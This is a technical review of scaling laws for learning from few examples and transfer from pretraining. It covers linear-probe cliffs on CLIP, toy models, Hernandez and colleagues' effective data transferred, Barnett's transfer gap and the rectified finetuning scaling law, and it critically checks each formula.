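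Nearest neighbours assumes nothing about the function's form. It copies the value of the closest training example, and its error falls as n^(−2/5). The table uses the curve 2·n^(−2/5), which Wang and colleagues plotted as a guide.

| Training examples | Least squares | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.32 |
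| 10,000 | 0 | 0.05 |

On log-log axes, the least-squares error 1 − n/5 has slope −n/(5 − n), which steepens from −0.25 at one example to −4 at four. The nearest-neighbour slope stays at −0.4. With d inputs, the nearest-neighbour exponent is 2/d, so with 100 inputs, halving the error would take 2^50 times as much data, while least squares would reach zero error at 100 examples.

Noise makes the drop in error less sudden. With 100 inputs and a little noise, the error of ordinary least squares rises as the number of examples approaches 100, because there are barely enough examples to determine the weights and the model fits the noise along with the function. A penalty on large weights removes this rise and leaves a more gradual drop around 100 examples.

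Least squares does well here because the true function is linear. If it were curved, least squares would quickly reach the error of the best linear fit and stay there, while nearest neighbours would keep improving. A restriction that lets a method learn from few examples can therefore also limit how much it gains from more. The error of the linear probes on CLIP followed this pattern, dropping steeply and then levelling off.

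### Well-separated classes

The toy model closest to a linear probe is one with two classes. Each class is a round cloud of points in d dimensions with a spread of 1, and the centres lie at a distance s on either side of the origin. The classifier averages the training examples, after flipping the sign of those in one class, to estimate the direction from one centre to the other. Wang and colleagues found that for large d the error is very close to

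Φ(−s / √(1 + d/(n·s²)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The next table gives the result for d = 10,000.

| Training examples | Error at s = 1 | Error at s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6% | 46.4% |
| 10 | 48.7% | 38.8% |
| 100 | 46.0% | 19.4% |
| 1,000 | 38.2% | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 24.0% | 0.22% |
| 100,000 | 17.0% | 0.14% |
| Unlimited | 15.9% | 0.13% |

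At s = 3, going from 100 to 1,000 examples cuts the error tenfold, while at s = 1 no tenfold increase in data cuts it by more than a factor of 1.6. Better separated classes give a lower floor and a much steeper drop. Later, the part of the error above the floor shrinks in proportion to 1/n for both values of s, so the late exponent does not depend on the separation. The three CLIP models showed the same pattern: their steep drops differed, but their late slopes were similar.

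Pretraining might make classes easier to separate. Photographs of cats and dogs overlap almost completely in their raw pixels. If pretraining turns those pixels into features that place the two classes far apart, a simple classifier needs only a few examples to find the line between them. BEiT's features may contain the same information, but in a form that a weighted sum cannot use to separate the classes.

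### A network that learns steeply with the right penalty

In the third toy problem, Wang and colleagues trained neural networks from random initial weights to learn a smooth pattern on a square. The pattern was built from sine and cosine waves with at most B = 2 cycles in each direction. It has (2B + 1)² = 25 free numbers, so in principle 25 distinct measurements determine it.

Twenty-five examples were not enough for ordinary networks. Their error followed a power law and then levelled off at a value that depended on the size of the network. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for high frequencies. During training, they evaluated the network at 20,000 random points, found the combination of allowed waves closest to its output, and added the remaining squared difference to the loss. With this penalty, the error dropped sharply near 25 examples.

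The 20,000 points have no labels, so the penalty contains no measurements of the pattern. It encodes the designers' knowledge that the pattern has no waves above B = 2. The networks show that a cliff does not require pretraining, at least when someone can specify the form of the answer in advance.

The count of 25 also excludes 512 labelled points, about 20 times the theoretical minimum, that Wang and colleagues used to decide when to stop training. They measured the final error on the same points. Comparing the curves with and without the penalty is still informative, because the extra points were used for both, but the experiment does not show a network learning the pattern from 25 labels alone. After the drop, the error rose and fell slightly as examples were added, which they could not explain.

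### Does steepness measure the match between prior and task?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the better a method's prior fits the task, the stronger the cliff. In the toy problems, the designers supply the prior by assuming linearity or penalizing high frequencies, whereas CLIP gets its prior from pretraining.

This account explains the failures only after the fact. CLIP's prior may suit animals and vehicles but not house numbers, and BEiT's features may not suit a linear probe, but Wang and colleagues had no measure of the match apart from the learning curve. If a shallow curve is the only evidence of a poor match, the claim can never be shown to be false. The account is a real explanation in the toy problems, because there one can compare the method's assumption with the true function before any learning takes place.

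Luo and colleagues found better evidence that the match matters separately from the amount of pretraining. They pretrained models on increasingly large subsets of ImageNet and tested them on new tasks with few examples. On most datasets, more pretraining data reduced the error. On Omniglot (handwritten characters) and ISIC (skin images), the error first fell and then rose as the pretraining data increased. The Omniglot task is not hard, since a simple model trained on other Omniglot characters makes almost no errors on it. More ImageNet data apparently moved the prior away from what these two tasks need.

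Bensaid and colleagues offer a way to put a number on part of the prior. CLIP and similar models can turn a class name into a point in the same space as the image features. Let σ² be the spread of a class's images around their centre and τ² the typical squared distance between that centre and the point for the class name, both per dimension. Under a simple model with normally distributed features, the best estimate of the centre is

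(n · average of the images + κ · name) / (n + κ), with κ = σ²/τ²

so the name is worth κ labelled images. With κ = 4, the name has half the weight when there are four images and a fifth when there are sixteen. Bensaid and colleagues measured values of 4 to 8 for models pretrained on images with captions, and about 1 for a model whose text component had been added cheaply afterward.

Their results also show a problem with using steepness to measure match. The table shows average errors on 11 image datasets for two frozen models. DINOv3 learned from images without captions, and its probe received no class names. PE-Core-L is a recent model of the CLIP type, and its probe used each class name as an extra example.

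| Images per class | DINOv3, no class names | PE-Core-L with class names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.0% | 12.9% |
| 8 | 16.9% | 9.7% |
| 16 | 13.8% | 8.6% |

From one image to sixteen, DINOv3's error falls by a factor of 2.8 and PE-Core-L's by only 1.5. Yet PE-Core-L has the better prior for these tasks, since its error is lower throughout. It improves less because it had less to learn. Its error was already 16.2% with class names and no images. A good enough prior makes the curve flat, so steepness can indicate how well the prior matches the task only among methods that start near chance.

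Wang and colleagues' claim therefore needs two corrections. First, a good prior reduces the number of examples needed to reach a given error, and a steep curve is one possible sign of this. Second, whether a prior matches a task also depends on the method used to read out the features, because a linear probe and full finetuning can behave differently on the same pretrained model.

### Few-example curves from other models

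Few researchers have measured learning curves for newer image models down to single examples, so the CIFAR-10 result has no close replication. The DINOv3 errors reported by Bensaid and colleagues, averaged over 11 datasets, have a log-log slope of −0.39 between one and eight images per class and −0.29 between eight and sixteen, flattening as an ordinary power law with a floor would. Random guessing would be wrong well over 90% of the time on these datasets, so most of the improvement had already happened by one image per class. If newer models have a cliff on this benchmark, it probably lies almost entirely before that point. Averaging could also hide cliffs on individual datasets.

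Luo and colleagues appear to contradict Wang and colleagues more directly. They varied the number of images per class for a network pretrained on only 38,400 images, and reported that linear classifiers and full finetuning both followed ordinary power laws. But they plotted log(error/(1 − error)) rather than log(error). A straight line on their axes becomes a curve that bends downward on log-log axes, where its slope at 50% error is 5/9 of its slope at 10% error. Their results are therefore compatible with a mild cliff, which is all the prior-match account would predict after so little pretraining.

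For language models, Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured whole curves, from 32 labels to a million. Their probes read a model's internal activations and judge, for example, whether a statement is true. The error is the probability that the probe ranks a random pair of one true and one false statement the wrong way round, so guessing gives 0.5. They fitted the formula

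error = E + (0.5 − E)·D₀/(D + D₀)

where D is the number of labels and D₀ is the number that takes the probe halfway from guessing to the floor. D₀ was 8,200 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 240 for one with 72 billion. At 1,000 labels, the fitted errors are about 0.46 and 0.14. The steepest log-log slope is about −0.26 for the small model and −0.49 for the large one. This agrees with the finding that better pretrained models have steeper cliffs, and it extends the pattern beyond images. The tasks were deliberately hard, with pairs of texts that differed only in the words that decided the label, which may be why even the largest model needed hundreds of labels.

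Results on specialised images are mixed, as the SVHN failure would suggest. *Adapting a Vision Foundation Model for Fracture Characterization in Acoustic Image Logs* (2026) used DINOv3 to find cracks in sound-based images of boreholes, with 5 to 80 labelled images. On one task, DINOv3 scored 47.5 with 5 images, while three models trained from scratch scored at most 33.1 with 80. On two other tasks, its advantage weakened or disappeared with the fewest labelled images, where steep learning would have helped most. In *Rethinking Foundation Models for Medical Image Classification* (2025), an earlier DINO model's accuracy on skin images was still improving considerably between 20 and 600 images per class. Eleven other pretrained models behaved similarly, which the paper describes as low data efficiency.

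How the features are read out matters in these fields too. *Making Euclid VIS Imaging AI-Ready* (2026) compared linear and deeper probes on DINOv2 features of galaxy images from the Euclid space telescope. With 1% of the labels, the deeper probe outperformed the linear one in all 12 comparisons, so the features contained information that the linear probe missed. But the deeper probe did no better than trivial guessing rules at recognising spiral galaxies. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), a test of models that classify infrastructure in satellite images, found that finetuning a strong pretrained model on a small labelled dataset beat training from scratch on a large one. Finetuning therefore needed far fewer labels, but a comparison at two dataset sizes cannot show whether the curve between them bends.

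The prior that lets a finetuned model learn steeply seems to improve much more slowly with pretraining data than the model does with examples of a new task. Prato, Guiroy and colleagues (2021) found in *Scaling Laws for the Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-trained Image Classifiers* that error on new classes with few examples falls as a power law in the amount of pretraining data. Luo and colleagues found a power law in the number of pretraining classes, but adding more images of the same classes soon stopped helping. A model may need only a few dozen images to learn a new task, but halving its error through more pretraining takes a large multiple of the original pretraining data.

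## How much task data pretraining replaces

A pretrained model needs fewer examples to reach a given error, so researchers can measure the value of pretraining by the amount of task data it replaces. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) measured this for language models that learned to predict Python code. When Python was scarce, pretraining on English replaced hundreds of times as much Python as the finetuning set contained. When Python was plentiful, the smallest models did worse with pretraining than without it.

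### Effective data transferred

Hernandez and colleagues trained Transformers of many sizes on Python, either from scratch, after pretraining on English text, or after pretraining on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. The effective data transferred, D_T, is the amount of extra Python data a from-scratch model would need to reach the same loss as a pretrained model of the same size. For example, if a pretrained model finetuned on 1 million characters of Python matches a from-scratch model trained on 50 million, pretraining has replaced 49 million characters.

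When Python was scarce, D_T followed a power law in two variables:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_F is the number of characters in the finetuning set, and N is the number of non-embedding parameters. The exponents describe how the transferred data grows, so they are not the α and β in the loss formulas for training from scratch.

| Pretraining data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
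| Half text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

For a model with 40 million parameters, pretrained on text and finetuned on 300,000 characters of Python, N^0.38 is about 774 and D_F^0.18 is about 9.7. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by 19,000 gives 1.4×10^8 characters, or 475 times the finetuning set. Hernandez and colleagues read a factor of about 1,000 off their plot for the same case. The two estimates differ by a factor of about two, which is small on a plot that spans several orders of magnitude, but it shows that the formula gives only the rough size of the effect.

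The pretraining text contained 24 billion characters. If the model read all of it once, about 170 characters of English replaced one character of Python.

In the same example, pretraining on the mix gives 5.5×10^8 characters, 3.8 times as much as text alone. The advantage shrinks to 2.6 times with 30 million characters of Python, so code in other languages helps most when there is little Python. Hernandez and colleagues treat α as a measure of how close the pretraining data is to the task, with a smaller α meaning closer. Since β was the same for both kinds of pretraining, they suggest that it depends only on the architecture and the task. For models pretrained on text, β is about twice α, so making the model ten times as large adds as much effective data as using 100 times as much Python. These results come from a single target language and from training settings that they had tuned for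 learning English from scratch.

Web text contains some Python, which could make the transfer look larger than it is. Without finetuning, the larger models did about as well as models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. To test whether Python already in the text explained this, Hernandez and colleagues added that much Python to it. If the existing Python had fully explained the result, with each character counting once, the effective data should have doubled, but it grew by a factor of 4.5. The existing Python could still have played a part. If it made up 0.086% of the text, and each character of Python counted 3.5 times when mixed with text, the effective data would have grown by the same factor. But most of the effective data would then come from learning Python alongside English rather than from the Python itself.

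### A lower start and a shallower slope

The next table applies the formula to the 40-million-parameter model, pretrained on text, with more and more Python.

| Finetuning characters | Effective data transferred | Total effective data | Transferred data per finetuning character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | 143 million | 475 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 218 million | 72 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 356 million | 11 |

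Increasing the task data from 300,000 to 3 million characters multiplies a from-scratch model's data by ten, but the finetuned model's effective data by only about 1.5. If that increase halves the from-scratch model's loss above the floor, it cuts the finetuned model's by only 12%. The finetuned model's loss starts far lower, but its curve is about a fifth as steep on log-log axes.

With 300,000 characters of task data, one more character raises the finetuned model's effective data by about 86 characters. The effective data is already 143 million characters, so this increase reduces the loss very little.

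The experiments cover different parts of the curve, which is why this seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that pretraining made the early part steeper. The smallest Python set had 100,000 tokens, so the measurements would not show a steep drop over the first few examples. The pretrained models also knew something about Python before finetuning began, whereas a linear probe on CIFAR-10 starts at chance. The image models that received class names had a shallow curve for the same reason.

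The formula also implies that the finetuning curve should steepen toward the from-scratch slope around the point where the finetuning set outgrows the transferred data, which is about 550 million characters for this model. The later rectified scaling law describes this slow start directly. On log-log axes the curve would bend downward, so it would meet the definition of cliff-learning even though it would never be steeper than the from-scratch curve. Real models may not behave this way, because Hernandez and colleagues found that their formula fits badly once Python is no longer scarce.

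With a small, fixed amount of Python, models trained from scratch stopped improving once they reached a certain size, while finetuned models kept improving as they grew. By the formula, a model 100 times as large has about 5.8 times as much transferred data.

### When pretraining hurts

Hernandez and colleagues call data scarce if a model has at most a tenth of what it needs to come within 1% of its best possible loss. Models with 1 million parameters passed that point with relatively little data. With more than 100 million characters of Python, they did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained first, so pretraining was equivalent to having less Python data. Even giving a small model 10 or 100 times as much Python as it could use did not close the gap. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, and suggest that pretraining can leave the weights in a state that is hard to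 change with further training.

Hernandez and colleagues did not test whether better training settings would solve the problem, and they allow that large models may behave differently. Better settings might help, since Luo and colleagues needed a careful search for learning rates when they used full finetuning on images. *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models* (Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues, 2024) reports a milder effect in a translation model with 3 billion parameters. With billions of tokens of translated text, pretraining brought little or no improvement over training from scratch, but the paper does not report the lasting damage that the smallest Python models showed.

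Ossification therefore has good support only in very small models. There is stronger evidence that pretraining loses its value when task data is ample, since this appeared at both scales.

### The transfer gap

Hernandez and colleagues varied the model and the finetuning set but not the amount of pretraining. Mikami and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Synthetic-to-Real Transfer*, proposed a law that includes it, for image models pretrained on computer-generated pictures and finetuned on real ones:

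L(p, f) = (A·p^(−α) + G)·f^(−β) + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining and f is the amount of finetuning data. With unlimited pretraining, the A·p^(−α) term disappears and the loss becomes G·f^(−β) + E, where G is the transfer gap. Only finetuning data can reduce the G·f^(−β) term.

In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Barnett (2024) fitted the law to a 2.8-billion-parameter language model from the Pythia family, whose developers published copies saved at many points during pretraining. Barnett finetuned 15 of these copies on five datasets, each in ten sizes from 10 to 1,100 tokens (about 800 words), for a total of 750 runs.

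The last two columns of the table, calculated from the fitted constants, show how much of the loss above the floor would disappear if pretraining continued forever and how much would disappear with ten times the finetuning data.

| Dataset | Gap G | Exponent β | Floor E | Unlimited further pretraining | Ten times the finetuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented encyclopedia | 2.570 | 0.123 | 0.538 | 2% | 25% |
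| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 0.126 | 1.367 | 7% | 25% |
| Company emails | 0.595 | 0.159 | 1.373 | 18% | 31% |
| Genome of a cat | 0.548 | 0.228 | 2.677 | 2% | 41% |
| Mathematics papers | 0.166 | 0.059 | 1.758 | 20% | 13% |

The encyclopedia has the largest gap. It contains biographies from a fantasy world, which GPT-3.5 wrote so that the Pythia model could not have seen the facts before. The mathematics papers have the smallest gap, and are the only dataset where further pretraining would help more than a tenfold increase in finetuning data.

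The gap G is a poor measure of how unfamiliar a dataset is, because it depends on both the dataset's distance from the pretraining data and how much learnable structure the dataset has. The emails have a larger gap than the mathematics papers, even though the model saw the emails during pretraining and not the papers. Barnett expected a large gap for the cat genome but found a small one. He suggests that the genome looks nearly random to the model, so there is little for it to learn from finetuning data.

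The fit also leaves the gap, its most important constant, uncertain for the mathematics dataset, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.17. If the gap is zero, enough pretraining would remove all the loss above the floor. For the encyclopedia, a version of the law without a floor predicted held-out runs just as well as the full version, so a few hundred tokens of finetuning data are not enough to determine where improvement ends.

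### Turning the gap into a data multiplier

Barnett's law also implies a figure for how much task data pretraining replaces. Suppose a pretrained model with f₁ finetuning tokens has the same loss as a from-scratch model with f₂. The exact form of the law uses p + 1 instead of p, so the pretraining term equals A when there has been no pretraining. E cancels, which leaves

(A·p^(−α) + G)·f₁^(−β) = (A + G)·f₂^(−β)

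and therefore

f₂ = f₁ · [(A + G) / (A·p^(−α) + G)]^(1/β)

Barnett's printed equation has (A + G·p^(−α)) / (A + G) in place of the fraction in square brackets. The printed fraction is less than 1 after any amount of pretraining, which would mean that pretraining always reduces the effective data.

For the encyclopedia, A is 284.8 and α is 0.730. After the full 143,000 pretraining steps, A·p^(−α) is 0.049, and the fraction is 287.3/2.62, or about 110. Since β is 0.123, the exponent 1/β is about 8.1, and 110 to that power is roughly 4×10^16. Finetuning on a thousand tokens of the encyclopedia would therefore be equivalent to training from scratch on 4×10^19 tokens, more than 100 million times the amount of text used in pretraining.

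The multiplier of 4×10^16 is not credible, because the experiment contains no from-scratch models. The least trained copy had already seen 537 million tokens. Extrapolated to zero pretraining, the law predicts a loss of about 217 for a model with ten finetuning tokens, while a model that guesses evenly among about 50,000 possible tokens has a loss of about 10.8. Replacing A + G with the guessing model's loss above the floor reduces the multiplier to about 66,000.

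The small exponent also amplifies any error in the fraction, raising it to the eighth power. With every other constant fixed, the 95% interval for β still allows multipliers from 3×10^13 to 2×10^21.

The law also assumes that models trained from scratch and pretrained models have the same exponent β. With the floor subtracted, their curves would be parallel on log-log axes, and the multiplier would be the same for any amount of finetuning data. But Hernandez and colleagues, who did train models from scratch, found that the multiplier fell from hundreds to about ten as the Python dataset grew. Parallel curves are more plausible with many examples, where Wang and colleagues found similar slopes for finetuning and training from scratch.

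### Whether pretraining could replace all of it

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fitted a simpler law to models with 1 to 16 billion parameters, which they finetuned for translation and summarisation:

L = A / (X^α · D_f^β) + E

D_f is the number of finetuning examples, and X is either model size or the amount of pretraining data. The law has the same form as Barnett's with a transfer gap of zero. By this formula, enough pretraining brings the loss down to E even with very little task data.

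Zhang and colleagues compared the multiplicative law with an additive one, A/X^α + B/D_f^β + E, in which pretraining does not reduce the loss that comes from having too little task data. The two laws make opposite predictions about unlimited pretraining, but they fitted the measurements almost equally well. For English–German translation, the average error on held-out runs with different amounts of pretraining was 0.0068 for the multiplicative law and 0.0069 for the additive one. For summarisation, the additive law had the lower error, 0.005 against 0.007. The amount of pretraining varied by a factor of only 3.4, which is too little to tell the two laws apart.

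The table uses the multiplicative law to show by what factor finetuning data would have to grow to have the same effect as doubling the model size or the pretraining data. These figures apply within the measured range, when finetuning changes all the weights.

| Task | Doubling the model | Doubling the pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 11 times | 2.6 times |
| English–Chinese translation | 5.4 times | 2.3 times |
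| Summarisation | 6.8 times | 2.4 times |

On every task, a larger model helped more than a longer pretraining run. The figures for pretraining data may even be too high, because Zhang and colleagues used copies of the model saved partway through one long run. Such copies usually do worse than a model whose training schedule was planned for that length. Barnett's fits have the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues also tested LoRA and prompt tuning, which keep the pretrained weights fixed and train a small number of new ones. Extra task data helped these methods much less than it helped full finetuning. On English–German translation, their exponents were 0.081 and 0.051, compared with 0.15 for full finetuning. As with linear probes on image models, training few weights worked well with a few thousand examples but fell behind full finetuning with millions.

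These laws provide no evidence about cliffs. For a fixed pretrained model, Barnett's law and Zhang's are both ordinary power laws in the amount of finetuning data, plus a floor, so they cannot bend downward on log-log axes. Zhang and colleagues used at least 100,000 examples for full finetuning. Barnett used as few as ten tokens, and a power law still fitted well, but a pretrained model does not start near chance at predicting the next word of a text.

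### Where more pretraining stops helping

Image models give better evidence on whether pretraining can replace all task data, because their results cover a much wider range of pretraining. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) collected more than 4,800 experiments with models of 10 million to 10 billion parameters. Each model had learned to classify images from a labelled collection of either 14 million or 303 million images. The researchers examined how well linear classifiers on the models' frozen features did on new tasks with 1 or 25 images per class.

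As accuracy on the pretraining task rose, accuracy on most new tasks rose too, but then levelled off well below 100%. They described the best models with the formula

error on the new task = k·(error on the pretraining task)^α + e

where e is the error that would remain if the model did the pretraining task perfectly. It plays much the same role as Barnett's transfer gap and floor together. If e came only from wrong or ambiguous labels in the new task, it would not depend on anything else. In fact it fell when the classifier had more images per class, and it changed with the collection used for pretraining. Some of the remaining error therefore came from a mismatch that task data could reduce and further pretraining on the same images could not.

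On tissue slides and aerial photographs of land use, two tasks where performance levelled off early, a classifier did at least as well with features from an earlier layer of the network as with features from the last layers. The mismatch was in the last layers, which had specialised in distinctions that the new task did not need. On ImageNet, which resembles the pretraining task, the later layers gave the best features.

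This is good evidence for a transfer gap in models pretrained on fixed class labels, the only kind Abnar and colleagues tested. However, they had to extend their curves to perfect pretraining accuracy, which no model reached. A model that learns from captions, or from images alone, might level off at a different accuracy. Even a change as small as a stronger penalty on the last layer's weights reduced accuracy on the pretraining task and raised it on some new tasks.

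In Isik and colleagues' translation experiments, more pretraining sometimes made results worse. They pretrained models on different languages, finetuned them on translated sentences, and scored their output with BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. For English to French, the BLEU score of a model pretrained only on English first rose with more pretraining and then fell, while its cross-entropy loss on the same task kept improving. This happened with finetuning sets of 42 million and 210 million tokens. Pretraining on German alone or Romanian alone had the same effect, but pretraining on French alone did not.

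Cross-entropy is measured on each word of a translation with the correct earlier words supplied, whereas BLEU scores a translation that the model has written by itself, so a model can improve on cross-entropy while getting worse on BLEU. Isik and colleagues did not find out why this happened here. The mismatch between languages cannot be the whole reason, because English-only pretraining caused no such fall for German or Romanian. But the result shows that the amount of task data pretraining replaces depends on the measure. The extra English text was still replacing French translations as measured by cross-entropy, but it had begun to reverse some of the BLEU gain from earlier pretraining.

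### Putting the task data into pretraining

All these laws assume that the model is trained on task data only after pretraining. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) instead mixed the finetuning data into pretraining as a small share of the tokens, repeated it many times, and then finetuned on it as usual. They work at or with DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data.

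The main model had 1 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens, mostly web text. Each specialized dataset had about 300 million tokens of music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs. If 5% of the pretraining tokens came from one of these datasets, the model went through that dataset about 33 times before finetuning.

| Special data | Reduction in loss after finetuning | Saving in pretraining tokens |
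|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times |

The saving is measured by comparing how many pretraining tokens each method needed to reach the same loss. It looks much larger than the reduction in loss because, late in pretraining, even a small improvement takes a great deal of text. On proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model beat an ordinary finetuned model with 3 billion parameters. On music it closed 81% of the gap to the larger model, and on chemistry 23%. A drop in loss of 1% or 2% is small, and the training settings and stopping points were chosen using the test loss, though this was done for both methods.

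They think the benefit comes from less overfitting. In finetuning, the model trains only on the special data and begins to memorise it after about five passes. In pretraining, the special data is mixed with general text, which seems to keep the model from memorising it, even over dozens of passes. The model that had already trained on the music data 33 times overfitted less during finetuning than a model training on it for the first time. Hernandez and colleagues' test with added Python is consistent with this, since each character of Python mixed into the text had the effect of several.

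The gain was larger when ordinary pretraining included less data resembling the task. In a separate test on English-to-Japanese translation, the gain rose from about 2% to 5% as the share of Japanese in the general text fell from 10% to 0.1%. But for music, proofs and chemistry, the usual statistical measures of similarity disagreed about which was closest to web text. Only the loss of an ordinary model after finetuning put the three in the right order.

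The method also needs a fairly large dataset. Mixing in 30 million tokens of music from the start helped in short pretraining runs but lost its advantage in long ones. Adding the music only during the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better. It made up 1% of the data in that stretch, so the model saw it about seven times. With 3 million tokens of music, the same schedule meant about 67 passes, and the model still overfitted.

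## Slow starts in finetuning curves and how to tell them from cliffs

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, found that a finetuned model's loss often fell slowly at first and only later settled into a power law. The transfer laws of Barnett and of Zhang and colleagues instead assume a power law from the first examples. A curve with a slow start bends downward on log-log axes, so it meets the definition of cliff-learning, although a slow start is nearly the opposite of learning a lot from a few examples.

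### Thirty language models on three tasks

Lin and colleagues finetuned 30 language models with 100 million to 7 billion parameters on English–Chinese translation, summarisation, and FLAN, a mixture of many tasks phrased as instructions. The training sets doubled in size from 200 examples up to about 1.6 million. They repeated every run three times and searched for good learning rates and batch sizes, so poor settings are unlikely to have caused the slow start, which they call the pre-power phase.

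No power law with a floor can describe this phase, because such a law's slope never gets steeper. Lin and colleagues proved that a more flexible version, (B/D^β + E)^α, where D is the number of finetuning examples, can't describe it either. Its average fitting error was 0.036, compared with 0.007 for their own formula, which also has four constants. They fitted the logarithm of the loss, so the two formulas typically missed the loss by about 3.6% and 0.7%.

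The averages hide large differences between models. The table shows errors on the translation task.

| Model | Parameters | Ordinary law | Lin and colleagues' law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT | 111 million | 0.113 | 0.010 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 256 million | 0.087 | 0.010 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 1.3 billion | 0.062 | 0.013 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 2.7 billion | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.101 | 0.009 |
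| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 0.128 | 0.041 |

In the Cerebras-GPT family, the ordinary law fits better as the models grow, until it needs almost no correction, but this doesn't happen in the GPT-2 family. The task matters too, since on summarisation the ordinary law's error stayed below 0.03 for every model. Lin and colleagues found that slow starts were longer on harder tasks and shorter for stronger models.

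### The rectified scaling law

Their formula, the rectified scaling law, is

L = B/(D_l + D^β) + E

D_l, called the pre-learned data size, represents what the model already knows about the task from pretraining. Without this term, the formula is an ordinary power law with a floor, which gives an infinite loss before finetuning. Including D_l makes that loss B/D_l + E.

Suppose B is 300, D_l is 100, β is 0.5 and E is 1. The table compares this curve with the same curve when D_l is zero.

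| Examples | Loss with head start | Slope | Loss without | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | | | |
| 100 | 3.73 | −0.03 | 31.00 | −0.48 |
| 1,000 | 3.28 | −0.08 | 10.49 | −0.45 |
| 10,000 | 2.50 | −0.15 | 4.00 | −0.38 |
| 40,000 | 2.00 | −0.17 | 2.50 | −0.30 |
| 100,000 | 1.72 | −0.16 | 1.95 | −0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | −0.10 | 1.30 | −0.12 |

The head start gives a lower loss and a shallower slope at every dataset size. (No real model would have a loss of 31, which is far worse than guessing.)

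Differentiating log(L) with respect to log(D) gives the slope:

slope = −β · [D^β/(D_l + D^β)] · [(L − E)/L]

The first bracket is the share of D_l + D^β that comes from finetuning, and the second is the share of the loss above the floor. Neither can exceed 1, so the curve is never steeper than −β. As data grows, the first share rises and the second falls, so the curve steepens and then flattens.

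Lin and colleagues showed that the turning point comes where D^β equals √(D_l² + B·D_l/E). In the example, D^β is 200 at that point, so D is 40,000, the loss is 2, and the slope is −1/2 × 2/3 × 1/2 = −1/6.

The result is simpler in terms of the starting loss, L₀ = B/D_l + E. Substituting the turning point into the formulas for the loss and the slope gives

loss at the steepest point = √(L₀·E)

steepest slope = −β · (√L₀ − √E)/(√L₀ + √E)

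With a starting loss L₀ = 4 and a floor E = 1, the steepest slope is a third of β. It reaches half of β only if the starting loss is nine times the floor. So a finetuning curve like this can bend downward over thousands of examples without being steep anywhere.

### What the pre-learned data size measures

The formula adds D_l to D^β, not to D, so D_l has to be raised to the power 1/β to convert it to a number of examples. In the example this gives 100², or 10,000 examples, at which point finetuning has halved the loss above the floor, from 3 to 1.5. If β were 0.4, the same D_l would correspond to 100,000 examples, so comparing D_l between two models is misleading unless they have the same β.

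The law also implies the effective data transferred, which Hernandez and colleagues measured for Python. A from-scratch model with the same B, β and E would need (D_l + D^β)^(1/β) examples to match the finetuned one. With the example's values, subtracting the D finetuning examples leaves 10,000 + 200·√D, which is 12,000 when D is 100 and 210,000 when D is a million. Hernandez and colleagues also found that transferred data grew with the finetuning set.

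Lin and colleagues think the earlier study missed the pre-power phase because its smallest datasets were already too large. The Python results suggest otherwise, because the finetuned curve was much shallower than the from-scratch one, as the rectified law predicts for a model still in its slow start.

A more serious problem is that stronger models left the pre-power phase earlier. If the slow start came from a head start, a model that knew more about the task should, with β unchanged, need more examples before finetuning made much difference. The GPT-2 models were pretrained almost entirely on English text, so they could not have had much of a head start in writing Chinese, yet the ordinary law fitted their translation results very badly. Their slow start looks more like Hestness and colleagues' small data region, in which a model has too few examples to learn anything useful. The rectified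 law fits both kinds of slow start because D_l only sets how high the curve starts and how long it stays there. Its good fit is therefore much better evidence for the shape of the curve than for interpreting D_l as "pre-learned data".

Lin and colleagues also noticed that almost all the models entered the power phase once their loss fell below 2.2, close to a threshold other researchers had reported for emergent abilities. They leave the reason open. The rectified law may explain it, because its curve is steepest where the loss equals √(L₀·E), which is about 2.2 for models with a starting loss L₀ near 4.8 and a floor E near 1. Loss per token also depends on how a model divides text into tokens, so a value shared by different model families may be partly a coincidence.

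### Later tests of the law

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LENSLLM*, observed the slow start again in 14 models, with the same range of dataset sizes. This replication by a separate group is useful but narrow, because the models and two of the three datasets also appear in the earlier study. The rectified law's predictions of test loss were off by 0.087 to 0.15, compared with 0.017 to 0.036 for their own version, which replaces D_l with a quantity calculated from the network during finetuning. These errors are not comparable with the 0.007 that Lin and colleagues reported, because that figure measures fit rather than prediction. The new quantity can change with dataset size, which gives the formula more freedom than a constant would.

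Zeng and colleagues also offer a theory of the two phases. They derive an upper limit on the loss that contains two terms, one proportional to n^(−3/4) and one to n^(−β₃), and attribute the slow start to the first and the power phase to the second. This cannot be the explanation, because a sum of two falling power laws only gets shallower on log-log axes, whichever exponent is larger, whereas the measured curves get steeper. An upper limit on the loss also doesn't determine the shape of the curve beneath it.

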